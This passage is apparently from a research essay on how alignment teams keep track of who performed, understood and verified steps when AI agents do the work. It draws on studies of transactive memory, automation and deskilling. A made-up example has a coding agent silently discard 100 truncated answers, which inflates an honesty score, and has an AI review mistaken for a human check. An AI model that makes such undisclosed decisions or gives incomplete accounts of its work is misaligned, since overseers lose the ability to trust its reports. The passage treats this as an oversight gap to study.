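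Another AI system could read the whole log. Gonzalez and colleagues propose that AI systems flag anomalies and people decide what the anomalies mean, but a person would then see only the steps the AI flagged. Gonzalez and colleagues also warn that AI systems can fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and that a model's explanations of its own output can be incomplete or misleading. Whoever reads the log should therefore give more weight to the commands and results than to the agent's account of why it chose them.

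The person who reads the agent's work might have a role like that of the evaluator on the bridge. A ship that uses an evaluator gives up a skilled person who could have helped with the calculations, and may find some errors later than if that person had been doing the work. When an agent does the calculations, the team gives up much less help by keeping a researcher free to watch. That researcher would have to follow the run as it happens, as the evaluator does, and know the work well enough to have done it.

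## What happens to that record when one member is an AI

Human colleagues keep track of what each other knows and does, so Ana, who knows that Ben runs most of the tests, can warn him about a fault before he asks. When a team adds an AI system, the other members have to learn what it does well, but it may not keep any record of what they know. Using an AI can also distort people's sense of what they know. Someone who gets an answer in seconds may feel that they already knew it, and then volunteer for work they couldn't explain or check.

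### An assistant that forgets its colleagues

*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who regularly used generative AI for tasks such as writing, programming and data analysis. Eleven used it daily or almost daily. The interviews averaged 29 minutes and covered the three signs of a transactive memory system.

Participants had learned which tasks suited the AI, but the AI had almost no information about what they knew. It could pick up a user's background during a conversation but lost it when the user opened a new one. "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again," one participant said. Colleagues remembered what this participant worked on and could start a conversation at a higher level. Colleagues also came to participants unprompted when they needed a participant's expertise, while the AI only reacted to what participants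 gave it.

This difference matters when something odd turns up mid-study. Ben would ask Ana about it, but an agent with no entry for her has to settle the matter itself or report it to whoever launched it, and that person may not recognise the problem.

Participants trusted the AI to improve the wording of a text whose content they had already checked, but not to supply facts that were new to them, so they added checks that they did not make with colleagues. One participant, for example, assumed that a supervisor's statements must be right because the supervisor was much smarter. In the original theory, people should stop consulting a source they find unreliable, but these users kept consulting the AI and verified what it gave them. Meske and colleagues therefore suggest that a person's directory entry for an AI includes a "trust marker", a reminder to check.

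A research team would want such reminders, although double-checking would count as a sign of low credibility on Lewis's questionnaire. But participants described their own habits, and nobody measured how often they checked or what they caught. The interviews also suggest that people may check an AI's work more carefully than a senior colleague's. If the senior colleague delegates to an AI and passes on the result, whoever receives it could lose the reminder to check.

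Participants gave instructions and the AI carried them out, a relationship one participant compared to that of a boss and an employee. The AI rarely asked questions or offered a different opinion. Colleagues did both, and a colleague's question often reveals that the person giving the instructions has misunderstood something.

Fourteen experienced users are too few to show how common any of this is. They also described assistants that wait for a prompt, whereas the agent in the persona study worked for six days and consulted AI reviewers during that time. Forgetting between conversations is a limit of particular products, not of AI in general. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) describes a system that gives language-model agents a lasting transactive memory, which holds a profile of each agent's abilities and a record of which combinations of agents suited which tasks. The system uses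 this memory to assign roles. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes that AI agents acting for different employees should ask one another what each employee decided and why.

A memory like this could tell an agent to take a scoring problem to Ana. It would be less useful for finding out whether anyone had checked Ana's program, because it records what people decided rather than what they verified. *Hivemind* also describes its records as only partial traces of what people know. Such a memory would let employees draw on each other's knowledge without interacting, which removes the conversations through which they learn who knows what. People might have less distinctive knowledge to offer, too. Meske and colleagues cite Fügener and colleagues (2021), who found that advice from an AI made people more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each of them.

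Researchers still dispute whether people and AI systems can form a transactive memory system. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, does not consider it evident that they can, despite the clear advantages of such systems in human teams. Hopf and colleagues (2024), whom Meske and colleagues also cite, argue that AI systems meet enough of the requirements to count as members. The disagreement depends partly on what membership requires. People can keep a record of what knowledge an AI can provide, much as they would for a good reference book, and that is enough for them to retrieve knowledge from it. But members who allocate work to each other and warn each other of problems must each keep a record of the other.

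### Intensive-care teams and an adaptive ventilator

The interviews covered individuals working with an AI, whereas *Human-AI teaming* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) observed whole teams. The researchers assigned 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss hospital to 45 teams of four and asked each team to diagnose and treat a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that automatically adjusts breathing support using measurements such as blood oxygen. Two intensive-care specialists scored each team's diagnosis and treatment from recordings, and the researchers split the teams at the median score.

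A trained coder marked each time someone consulted the ventilator, asked a colleague for information, proposed a new diagnosis or voiced a doubt. The analysis covered 9,850 such events and what immediately followed each one. The table gives z-values, which measure how much more or less often one event directly followed another than expected by chance. Values above 1.96 or below −1.96 count as statistically significant.

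| | Better teams | Weaker teams |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis proposed after consulting the ventilator | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Doubt voiced after consulting the ventilator | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| New diagnosis proposed after asking a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Doubt voiced after asking a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |

After consulting the ventilator, the better teams were more likely than the weaker ones to raise new ideas and objections. They consulted it about 16 times per 20 minutes, compared with 19 for the weaker teams, but this difference was not significant. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict a colleague when they can point to a machine, because they are less afraid of being blamed personally. They also warn that people who rely on the machine in this way may stop voicing their own doubts.

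The study was observational, so skilled teams may have made better use of every source. A significant association in one half of the teams but not the other is also weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between the two halves. The analysis looked only at the next event, and a question to a colleague may often lead to another question, so the negative values for asking a colleague do not necessarily mean that colleagues suppress ideas.

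The ventilator also differs from a language model in ways that probably helped these teams. It measures the patient's lungs, so anyone who uses it to challenge a diagnosis adds separate evidence. In one example, a clinician rejects a colleague's diagnosis because the ventilator shows shallow breaths and the clinician can't hear a clear sound from the right lung. A language model often comments on a colleague's hypothesis without having measured anything. Everyone in the study had also used the ventilator for at least six months, and for almost three years on average, which is long enough to learn what it does well and where it fails.

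### Dividing the work and reworking the output

Among students, careful thinking was also more closely related to how they used AI than to how confident they felt using it. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, surveyed 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. They asked the students about their experience with AI, their confidence in working with it, how they divided and coordinated work with it, and whether they reworked its output or went beyond it.

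Students who divided and coordinated the work more deliberately, or who reworked the output more, were more likely to report critical thinking. Experience with AI was related to critical thinking only through these two habits. How credible students found the AI was almost unrelated to critical thinking (a correlation of 0.03). This fits poorly with a simple version of the theory, in which trust in a partner's knowledge is one sign that the arrangement works.

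The correlations were 0.17 for dividing the work and 0.14 for reworking the output, so each habit accounts for no more than about 3% of the variation in the answers. The answers came from one yes-or-no question about whether students had "ever engaged in reflective or critical thinking" on an academic task with AI. A student who looked up one fact and a student who verified every claim would both say yes. Students who said yes also had to name a tactic, such as cross-checking with other sources, but the survey did not record whether they had found any errors.

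Students answered the survey at a single point in time, so those who already think critically may be the ones who divide work carefully. Akgun and Toker also dropped several factors unrelated to critical thinking, then fitted their model to the same students, which tends to make a model look better than it would on a new group. The survey is a reason to study how people divide work with AI, but it can't show that dividing it better would make them catch more mistakes.

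Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about confidence in more detail in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. According to Akgun and Toker, workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task reported thinking less critically about it. Those who were more confident that they could do the task themselves, or evaluate the AI's output, reported thinking more critically. These are again self-reports, and the direction of causation is uncertain. People may think less because they trust the AI, or they may trust it most on routine tasks that need little thought.

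The three kinds of confidence are easy to confuse. Akgun and Toker reused Lee's questions but asked about working with AI in general, and their students' answers merged into a single overall confidence. If a team asks its members whether they feel confident using AI, someone who can judge the output and someone who assumes it is right could both say yes. Asking about one step of one study would separate them better.

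One experiment suggests that changing the order of work can alter how much people trust an AI. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to three ways of using a small language model in class. One group had to reason through each task before consulting the model. Another could consult it at any time but had to check its output against course materials, and the third could use it freely. The researchers chose a small model because it made enough mistakes for students to notice.

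After adjusting for students' starting scores, the group that reasoned first rated the AI's credibility lowest at the end of the course, at 5.65, compared with 6.22 for the group that had to evaluate the output and 6.60 for the unrestricted group. Only the difference between 5.65 and 6.60 was statistically significant, and just 42 students completed all three surveys. Islam and colleagues did not measure whether the more sceptical students caught more errors. Lower trust is an improvement only if the students had trusted the model too much, which seems likely with a small model but less clear with a strong one.

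### Mistaking access for knowledge

A person's directory also includes an entry for what he knows himself. Ben will ask Ana only if he recognizes that he doesn't know something. If a tool makes him overrate his knowledge, he will ask too rarely, and he may offer to check work he doesn't understand.

Wegner later helped extend the theory of transactive memory to the internet. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) reported that people use search engines much as they use knowledgeable partners, remembering where to find information instead of the information itself. In one experiment, people who typed out trivia statements remembered them less well if they expected the computer to save them. *The cost of saving*, which examines how photos and screenshots impair memory, credits this work as the first to show that relying on technology to save information makes it harder to remember.

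Another of their results has been harder to replicate. After difficult trivia questions, participants did a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning, and were slower when the words related to the internet. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer automatically makes people think of the internet. Two attempts to replicate this effect, both part of a large project, failed, though Sparrow objected to parts of their design. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (Hesselmann, 2020) reports another attempt, which was inconclusive. The failures don't affect the finding about saved information, which came from a different task. But forgetting what a computer has saved is a reasonable way to divide labour, and it does no harm as long as people know they have forgotten.

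Other experiments found that they often don't know. In nine experiments that Fisher, Goddu and Keil published in 2015, people considered questions such as how a zipper works. Half of them searched online for the answers, and the others received the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The searchers rated themselves higher, even when their searches had turned up nothing useful, so what they had learned could not explain the difference.

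Ratings like these don't show that the searchers were wrong about themselves, but a later series of experiments compared people's predictions with their performance. Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are* describes how the researcher Adrian Ward gave people a knowledge test, then asked how well they would do on a second test without outside sources. Those who had used Google on the first test predicted higher scores than those who had not, but according to the magazine The Psychologist, they did no better.

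Searching the internet may inflate people's confidence for at least two reasons. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, suggest that glancing at the list of search results makes the page people then open feel familiar, and that they may mistake this familiarity for having already known its content. Ward's experiments suggest that the search engine's speed also contributes, because a version of Google that delayed its results by 25 seconds did not inflate people's confidence.

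A chatbot doesn't usually show a list of results, but it answers quickly. If speed is the main cause, a researcher who asks a chatbot small questions all day would be at greater risk than one who waits two days for an agent's report. The researcher who waited would at least remember not having done the work, but could still misjudge how well they understand the report.

### The same mistake with language models

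Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. On average, they solved 12.98 problems but believed they had solved 16.50. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI solved 9.45 on average.

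Much of this overestimate may have come from participants overrating the AI. They thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.74 problems on its own, about four more than the 13.65 it averaged in 100 test runs. They also seem to have overrated themselves. They thought they would have solved 11.61 without it, about two more than the unaided sample had managed, although this compares two different groups of people.

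A checker needs to know which particular answers are wrong, and participants were poor at this too. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 in correct answers and 77 in incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person were compared at random, the person was more confident in the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the participants, confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

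People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was small (0.21) and the questionnaire was designed for non-experts, so the result is weak evidence about people who build or study these systems. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that technical knowledge protects against overestimating one's score.

Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, which paid 452 people for judging their own performance accurately and included a group that worked without AI. Both experiments used short problems with known answers, and the first used a model from May 2024. A current model would probably solve nearly all of these problems, which would make a guess of 16.50 too low. The weak link between confidence and correctness is more worrying for research, because a reviewer who finds most of an agent's output right still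 has to find the part that is wrong.

Studies of other tasks have found similar results. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with varying amounts of AI support for memory and judgement, and confidence matched accuracy most closely among those who had no support. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites an experiment in which students practised with unrestricted access to a language model, did worse on a later exam without it, and did not recognise the decline. People who have lost some skill may therefore not know to say so when a team asks who can check something.

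The design of the assistant also seems to matter. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people, most of them students, studied a concept and then attempted a logic puzzle with one of four assistants. Users of a standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher graded their explanations at 1.90 out of 3, and they scored 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. Users of a version that gave guided hints scored 45% higher on the puzzle and reported no greater workload.

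This was the clearest difference in the experiment. Another version, which encouraged users to explain ideas themselves, brought ratings and grades for the concept closer together (4.32 out of 5 and 2.36 out of 3), but its advantage in grades was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that assistants differ, but all four groups used some form of AI, so it can't show whether people would have judged themselves more accurately without one.

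None of these experiments tested scientists on questions from their own field. In their 2024 *Nature* perspective on illusions of understanding, Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists face the same overconfidence and two other problems. Scientists may believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools, or they may assume the tools are objective when the tools reflect the views of the people who made them and the data. The experiments on overconfidence don't test for these other two problems. An alignment team could test for overconfidence directly by asking researchers to rate how well they understand an agent's analysis and then to explain it without the agent.

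### A record for three researchers and two agents

Suppose Ana, Ben and their colleague Chloe run an honesty test on a model themselves, and later use two AI agents to repeat it on a new model. The coding agent writes and runs programs. The grading agent reads the tested model's answers and labels each one honest, dishonest or a refusal. The table below, a made-up example, shows the team's beliefs about who did each step, which people could explain it and who checked it.

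| Step | Before: did it | Before: could explain it | Before: checked it | After: did it | After: could explain it | After: checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define a dishonest answer | Ana | Ana, Ben | Ben | Ana | Ana, Ben | Ben |
| Write the test questions | Chloe | Chloe, Ana | Ana | Coding agent | Chloe | Chloe |
| Run the test | Ben | Ben, Chloe | Nobody | Coding agent | Ben | Nobody |
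| Remove unusable answers | Ben | Ben, Ana | Ana | Coding agent | | |
| Grade the answers | Ana | Ana, Ben | Ben | Grading agent | Ben | Ben |
| Analyse the results | Ben | Ben, Chloe | Chloe | Coding agent | Chloe | Chloe |
| Write the conclusion | Chloe | All three | Ana, Ben | Chloe | All three | Ana, Ben |

The record had a gap before the team used agents, since nobody checked how Ben ran the test. But the team knew about this gap and could decide whether to accept it. Delegation also means that only one person could explain most of the agents' steps. When Ben did the analysis, Chloe learned about it by checking his work, and either of them could have answered a question from Ana.

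The agents' logs can help fill in the columns for who did each step. The columns for who could explain a step are harder to fill in, because the obvious method is to ask people, and people who have worked with AI tend to overrate what they know. Celiktutan and colleagues (2024), whose work Meske and colleagues summarise, also found that people who produce work with AI credit themselves with a larger contribution than they credit to others who do the same. They assume that they used the AI for inspiration, while others handed the work over to it.

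The two blank cells are for a step that the coding agent took and nobody on the team knows about. The model gave 1,000 answers, and the agent discarded 100 because they had been cut off at a length limit. The grading agent labelled 846 of the remaining 900 honest, a score of 94%. If only 60 of the discarded answers were honest, the score for all 1,000 would be 90.6%.

When Ben did this step himself, he had to decide what to do with the broken answers, and he mentioned the problem to Ana. The coding agent made the same decision in one line of code. That line is in the log, but the team would look for it only if somebody thought to ask how many answers the score included. The table shows the gap because it has a row for the step. The team's real record would probably have no such row, and a list of completed checks would not show that one was missing.

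The table wrongly lists Chloe as having checked the analysis. She only asked the grading agent to review the coding agent's program. The grading agent reported no problems, and she wrote "checked" in the team's chat. Ana and Ben took this to mean that a colleague had read the program, so neither of them read it.

Nobody lied, and the three researchers agree about who did the check. Their directories are shared but inaccurate. Asking all three who did the check would not reveal the mistake, because Ana and Ben would name Chloe, and Chloe would agree. Asking Chloe what she had looked at, or how the program compares the new model with the old one, would reveal it. The correct entry is "grading agent, at Chloe's request". With that entry, Ana and Ben would know that no person has read the program yet.

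This error can also undo the extra caution that Meske's participants described. They knew when they were dealing with an AI and checked what it gave them. Once Chloe's name replaces the agent's, Ana and Ben trust the result as a colleague's work, and nothing reminds them to verify it.

In March, Ben checked the grading agent by labelling 200 answers himself, and found that it disagreed with him on six, or 3%. In May, the agent's developer updated the underlying model. The new version labels many refusals as honest and would disagree with Ben on 24 of the same answers, or 12%. The table still lists Ben's check, which was accurate when he made it but applies to a system the team no longer uses.

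A team may not notice when its AI model changes, because an updated version can keep the same name, accept the same instructions and return answers in the same format. The assembly groups that replaced a member kept following their old arrangement even though they could see that a new person had joined. The intensive-care staff had years to learn how their ventilator behaved, but a team that uses a language model may have to relearn its behavior after each update.

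This fault is the easiest of the three to repair if the entry includes the date and the version Ben tested. Ben still has his 200 labelled answers, so the team can run them through the updated grading agent and compare the results with his labels. This would reveal the rise from 3% to 12% without anyone grading new answers by hand.

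## Whether delegation wears down the skill that checking needs

Ben could test the updated grading agent because he knows how to label answers himself. If agents do all the grading for two years, he may get worse at labeling, and a colleague who joins during that time may never learn how. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described both problems in industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and a human operator watched it.

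An operator in such a plant has to notice when the computer goes wrong and then take over. Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator takes over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal running. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also argued that people understand a process only by acting on it and seeing whether the action worked, so classroom teaching can't replace practice.

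Operators need skill to watch a process as well as to take it over, because they can't see that it is misbehaving unless they know how it should behave. Plants also use computers for some decisions because computers make them better than people do. The operator then can't verify each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. A researcher who reads an agent's conclusion but can't redo the analysis is in much the same position.

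The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument and does not measure how quickly anyone lost a skill. Some of the operators it describes also had only minutes to act, whereas a researcher can usually take a day to relearn something.

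### Three reasons for doing worse without AI

People who have used AI may do worse without it because they never learned the skill, have lost it, or are temporarily making less effort. Suppose Chloe overlooks a faulty statistical test in an agent's analysis. She may never have learned when that test is valid, she may have forgotten, or she may know but not have made the effort to check.

A researcher who never learned the skill that checking needs will need someone to teach her. If she learned it but forgot, a little practice may bring it back, and if she just didn't bother to check, a stronger reason to look may be enough.

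A single test without AI can't distinguish between these explanations. To study learning, researchers need people who are new to a skill. To study loss, they need to test people who already have the skill, once before those people start using AI and again some time after they stop. To study effort, researchers can repeat the test after a break or pay people for doing well.

### Learning less in the first place

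Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half could consult an AI assistant that would write the full solution on request, and the rest worked without it. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested finding faults in code, reading code and understanding concepts, skills that Shen and Tamkin consider important for supervising AI-written code.

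The programmers who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 65% for the others. (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not significant. Four of the 26 people without AI, however, ran out of time on the second task.

The gap was widest for finding faults and narrowest for reading code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the tasks, in which both groups read code but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They had not planned this comparison, and the trial was small, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, people who delegate miss out most on learning to find faults, which is the skill a checker needs most.

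Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
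| Began with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or verify the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who used AI to understand the code scored at least as well as those who worked without it. The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the AI to fix or verify their code, much as Chloe asked the grading agent to review the analysis program. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better programmers.

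Because everyone was new to Trio, the trial can show that people learned less but not that they lost a skill. It also tested them within minutes of the task. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also includes a later test. Straight after a programming session, 22 of 26 students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 14 of 29 who had used it. At the later test, 12 of those 29 could not recall any line, compared with one of the 26. However, the students without AI had worked almost twice as long on one task, which may explain some of the difference.

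Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger trial at a high school in Turkey, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some had only their textbooks and notes, some had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and some had GPT Tutor, a guided version with safeguards to protect learning.

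*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that after the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. The 17% compares different students, so it doesn't mean that anyone knew less mathematics after the sessions than before. GPT Base users seem to have learned less from their practice because they used the AI as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch".

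AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some students access to AI during a study session, then tested everyone without it. Students without AI improved by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), and AI access added about a quarter of a standard deviation more. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students given AI were more likely to break the test rules, but AI access still added 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations when rule-breakers were excluded, depending on how the researchers identified them.

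*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

The results may differ partly because people had different goals. Contractor and Reyes set a session aside for learning, while Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. A researcher with an agent and a deadline is more like the programmers. Goals can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish students were also there to learn. The kind of help also seems to matter. Bastani and colleagues provide the best evidence for this because they assigned students to guided or unguided help instead of letting them choose.

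### Trying less for a while

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people immediately after taking away an AI assistant. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an assistant that had each solution and would give it on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

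The other two experiments followed the same plan with a short test at the start. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test at the start | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

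The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but could keep equally weak ones in the AI group, because the assistant had given them the answers. When the researchers based exclusions on the test at the start instead, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer significant.

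In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarifications and 89% for those who had not used the assistant. The groups had started with similar scores, but people had again chosen for themselves how to use the assistant.

Adults don't forget how to multiply fractions in ten minutes, so these experiments can't show the loss of an established skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers come to expect them, which makes ordinary work feel harder. Practice could also explain part of the result, since the group without AI had just worked through a series of similar problems. The extra skipping in two of the experiments suggests that people were making less effort. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because Liu and colleagues did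 not retest people later.

Even a brief drop in effort could matter for checking, because a reviewer who skips a tedious step leaves no wrong answer for anyone to notice. But the effect may be smaller in a research team, because a researcher who has to defend a result has more reason to persist than the participants, who had little reason to care about fractions.

Work done with AI is also a poor guide to what people can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could request AI help only in the second. Their results with AI overstated how well they did afterwards. In the last phase, those who had requested help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. However, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help.

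### Losing a skill already held

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others.

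The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

These doctors already had the skill, so the fall doesn't mean they had failed to learn it. But the AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies almost doubled. The new patients may have differed in ways that Budzyń and colleagues could not adjust for, and the doctors may have been busier.

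The result is harder to interpret because the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients with the AI on, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. The system normally improves detection, so the rate should have risen. Either the patients had changed or the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, even with help.

If the AI did cause the fall, it may have reduced the doctors' effort rather than their skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which might have helped distinguish a hurried search from a loss of skill.

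Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing for a lasting loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. (Polyps are growths that include adenomas.)

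| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when the researchers measured their unaided work, so their decline may have been temporary.

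However, the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. AI had also made no measurable difference to their detection rate while they were using it, so they may have relied on it too little for their performance to drop much when it was removed.

Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in procedures without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in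 an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures for doctors who had trained with AI, but the study compared only six people.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI erodes experts' existing skills is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people learn less from a new task when they delegate it.

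### Whether reviewing AI work trains the checker

Researchers who get worse at doing the work might still get better at checking it, because checking is partly a separate skill. An editor can see what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one. A researcher who reviews agents' work every day also sees many more experiments than one who runs each by hand. And if agents make mistakes that no junior colleague would, reviewing their work may be the best way to learn to recognize those mistakes.

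*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, gives this argument some support. Almost 37% described taking on work they could not do before, and about 12% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents. Developers also reported learning new skills from AI and writing down standards they had previously applied without stating. The paper proposes that developers' judgement can grow alongside the AI's skill, but the survey relied on their own accounts and did not test their judgement.

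Shen and Tamkin's quiz results suggest that reviewing trains some parts of checking better than others. The AI group came closest to the group without AI in reading code, which both had practised, and fell furthest behind in finding faults, which the AI group had practised less. Reviewers who only read good work may therefore learn to read fluently without learning to find faults.

Researchers will also encounter fewer faults as agents improve. Suppose Ben reviews five analyses a week and one in 20 contains a serious fault. He will encounter about 13 faults a year, and if he misses half of them, he will practise on only six or seven. Bainbridge expected something similar in industrial plants, and suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

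Ben can learn from a fault he missed only if he later finds out about it, so reviewing is more likely to train checkers on crisp tasks than on hard-to-supervise ones. None of these studies tested this directly by having some people review AI work and others do the work themselves, then comparing how many errors each group found.

### Researchers with years of experience

Hardly any of the evidence comes from experienced researchers. The colonoscopy doctors were experts, but their task was to spot shapes on a screen. Noticing that a measure is circular takes a different kind of knowledge, and nobody has measured how quickly that knowledge fades. Anthropic's figures suggest that people still make most planning decisions in coding sessions, so researchers who do the same may keep exercising some of their judgement while becoming less familiar with the details of running an experiment.

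Experience offers less protection when the work is new. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, 29 of the 52 programmers had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. At every level of experience, those who worked without AI scored higher on average, so knowing how to program did not make up for delegating the part they had yet to learn. Similarly, an alignment researcher who takes up a new interpretability method may never learn how the method fails if an agent applies it from the start.

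Highly skilled people may use AI differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had been on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper's explanation is that these contests select for skill that people have without AI, so they admit programmers who use AI to support practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute.

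Today's senior alignment researchers went through a similar selection, since they had to build their skills before agents could do the work. They can still check an agent's analysis, but that is weak evidence about whether people who start now will be able to.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 developers about learning with AI early in their careers. Most said this tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Some protected themselves with personal rules, such as "I don't use any function I haven't understood the reason for". Most no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something and went to them only about project conventions, business rules and system design. This gives senior colleagues fewer chances to notice when someone doesn't understand the code.

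All of these tests also took the AI away, but reviewers will normally have its help. That help might make up for some missing skill, or it might add errors. It can't help a team find out who could check its work without AI. Ana and Ben could go on catching errors for years while Chloe and those who join after her learn less than they did, and the team might not notice until Ana and Ben had left.

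## How AI help changes the errors people catch

Asking a second AI model whether an agent's analysis is sound can change which errors a reviewer catches. The model may help the reviewer notice an invalid comparison they would have missed. But if the model finds no problems, the reviewer may stop reading before reaching a fault they would have found alone.

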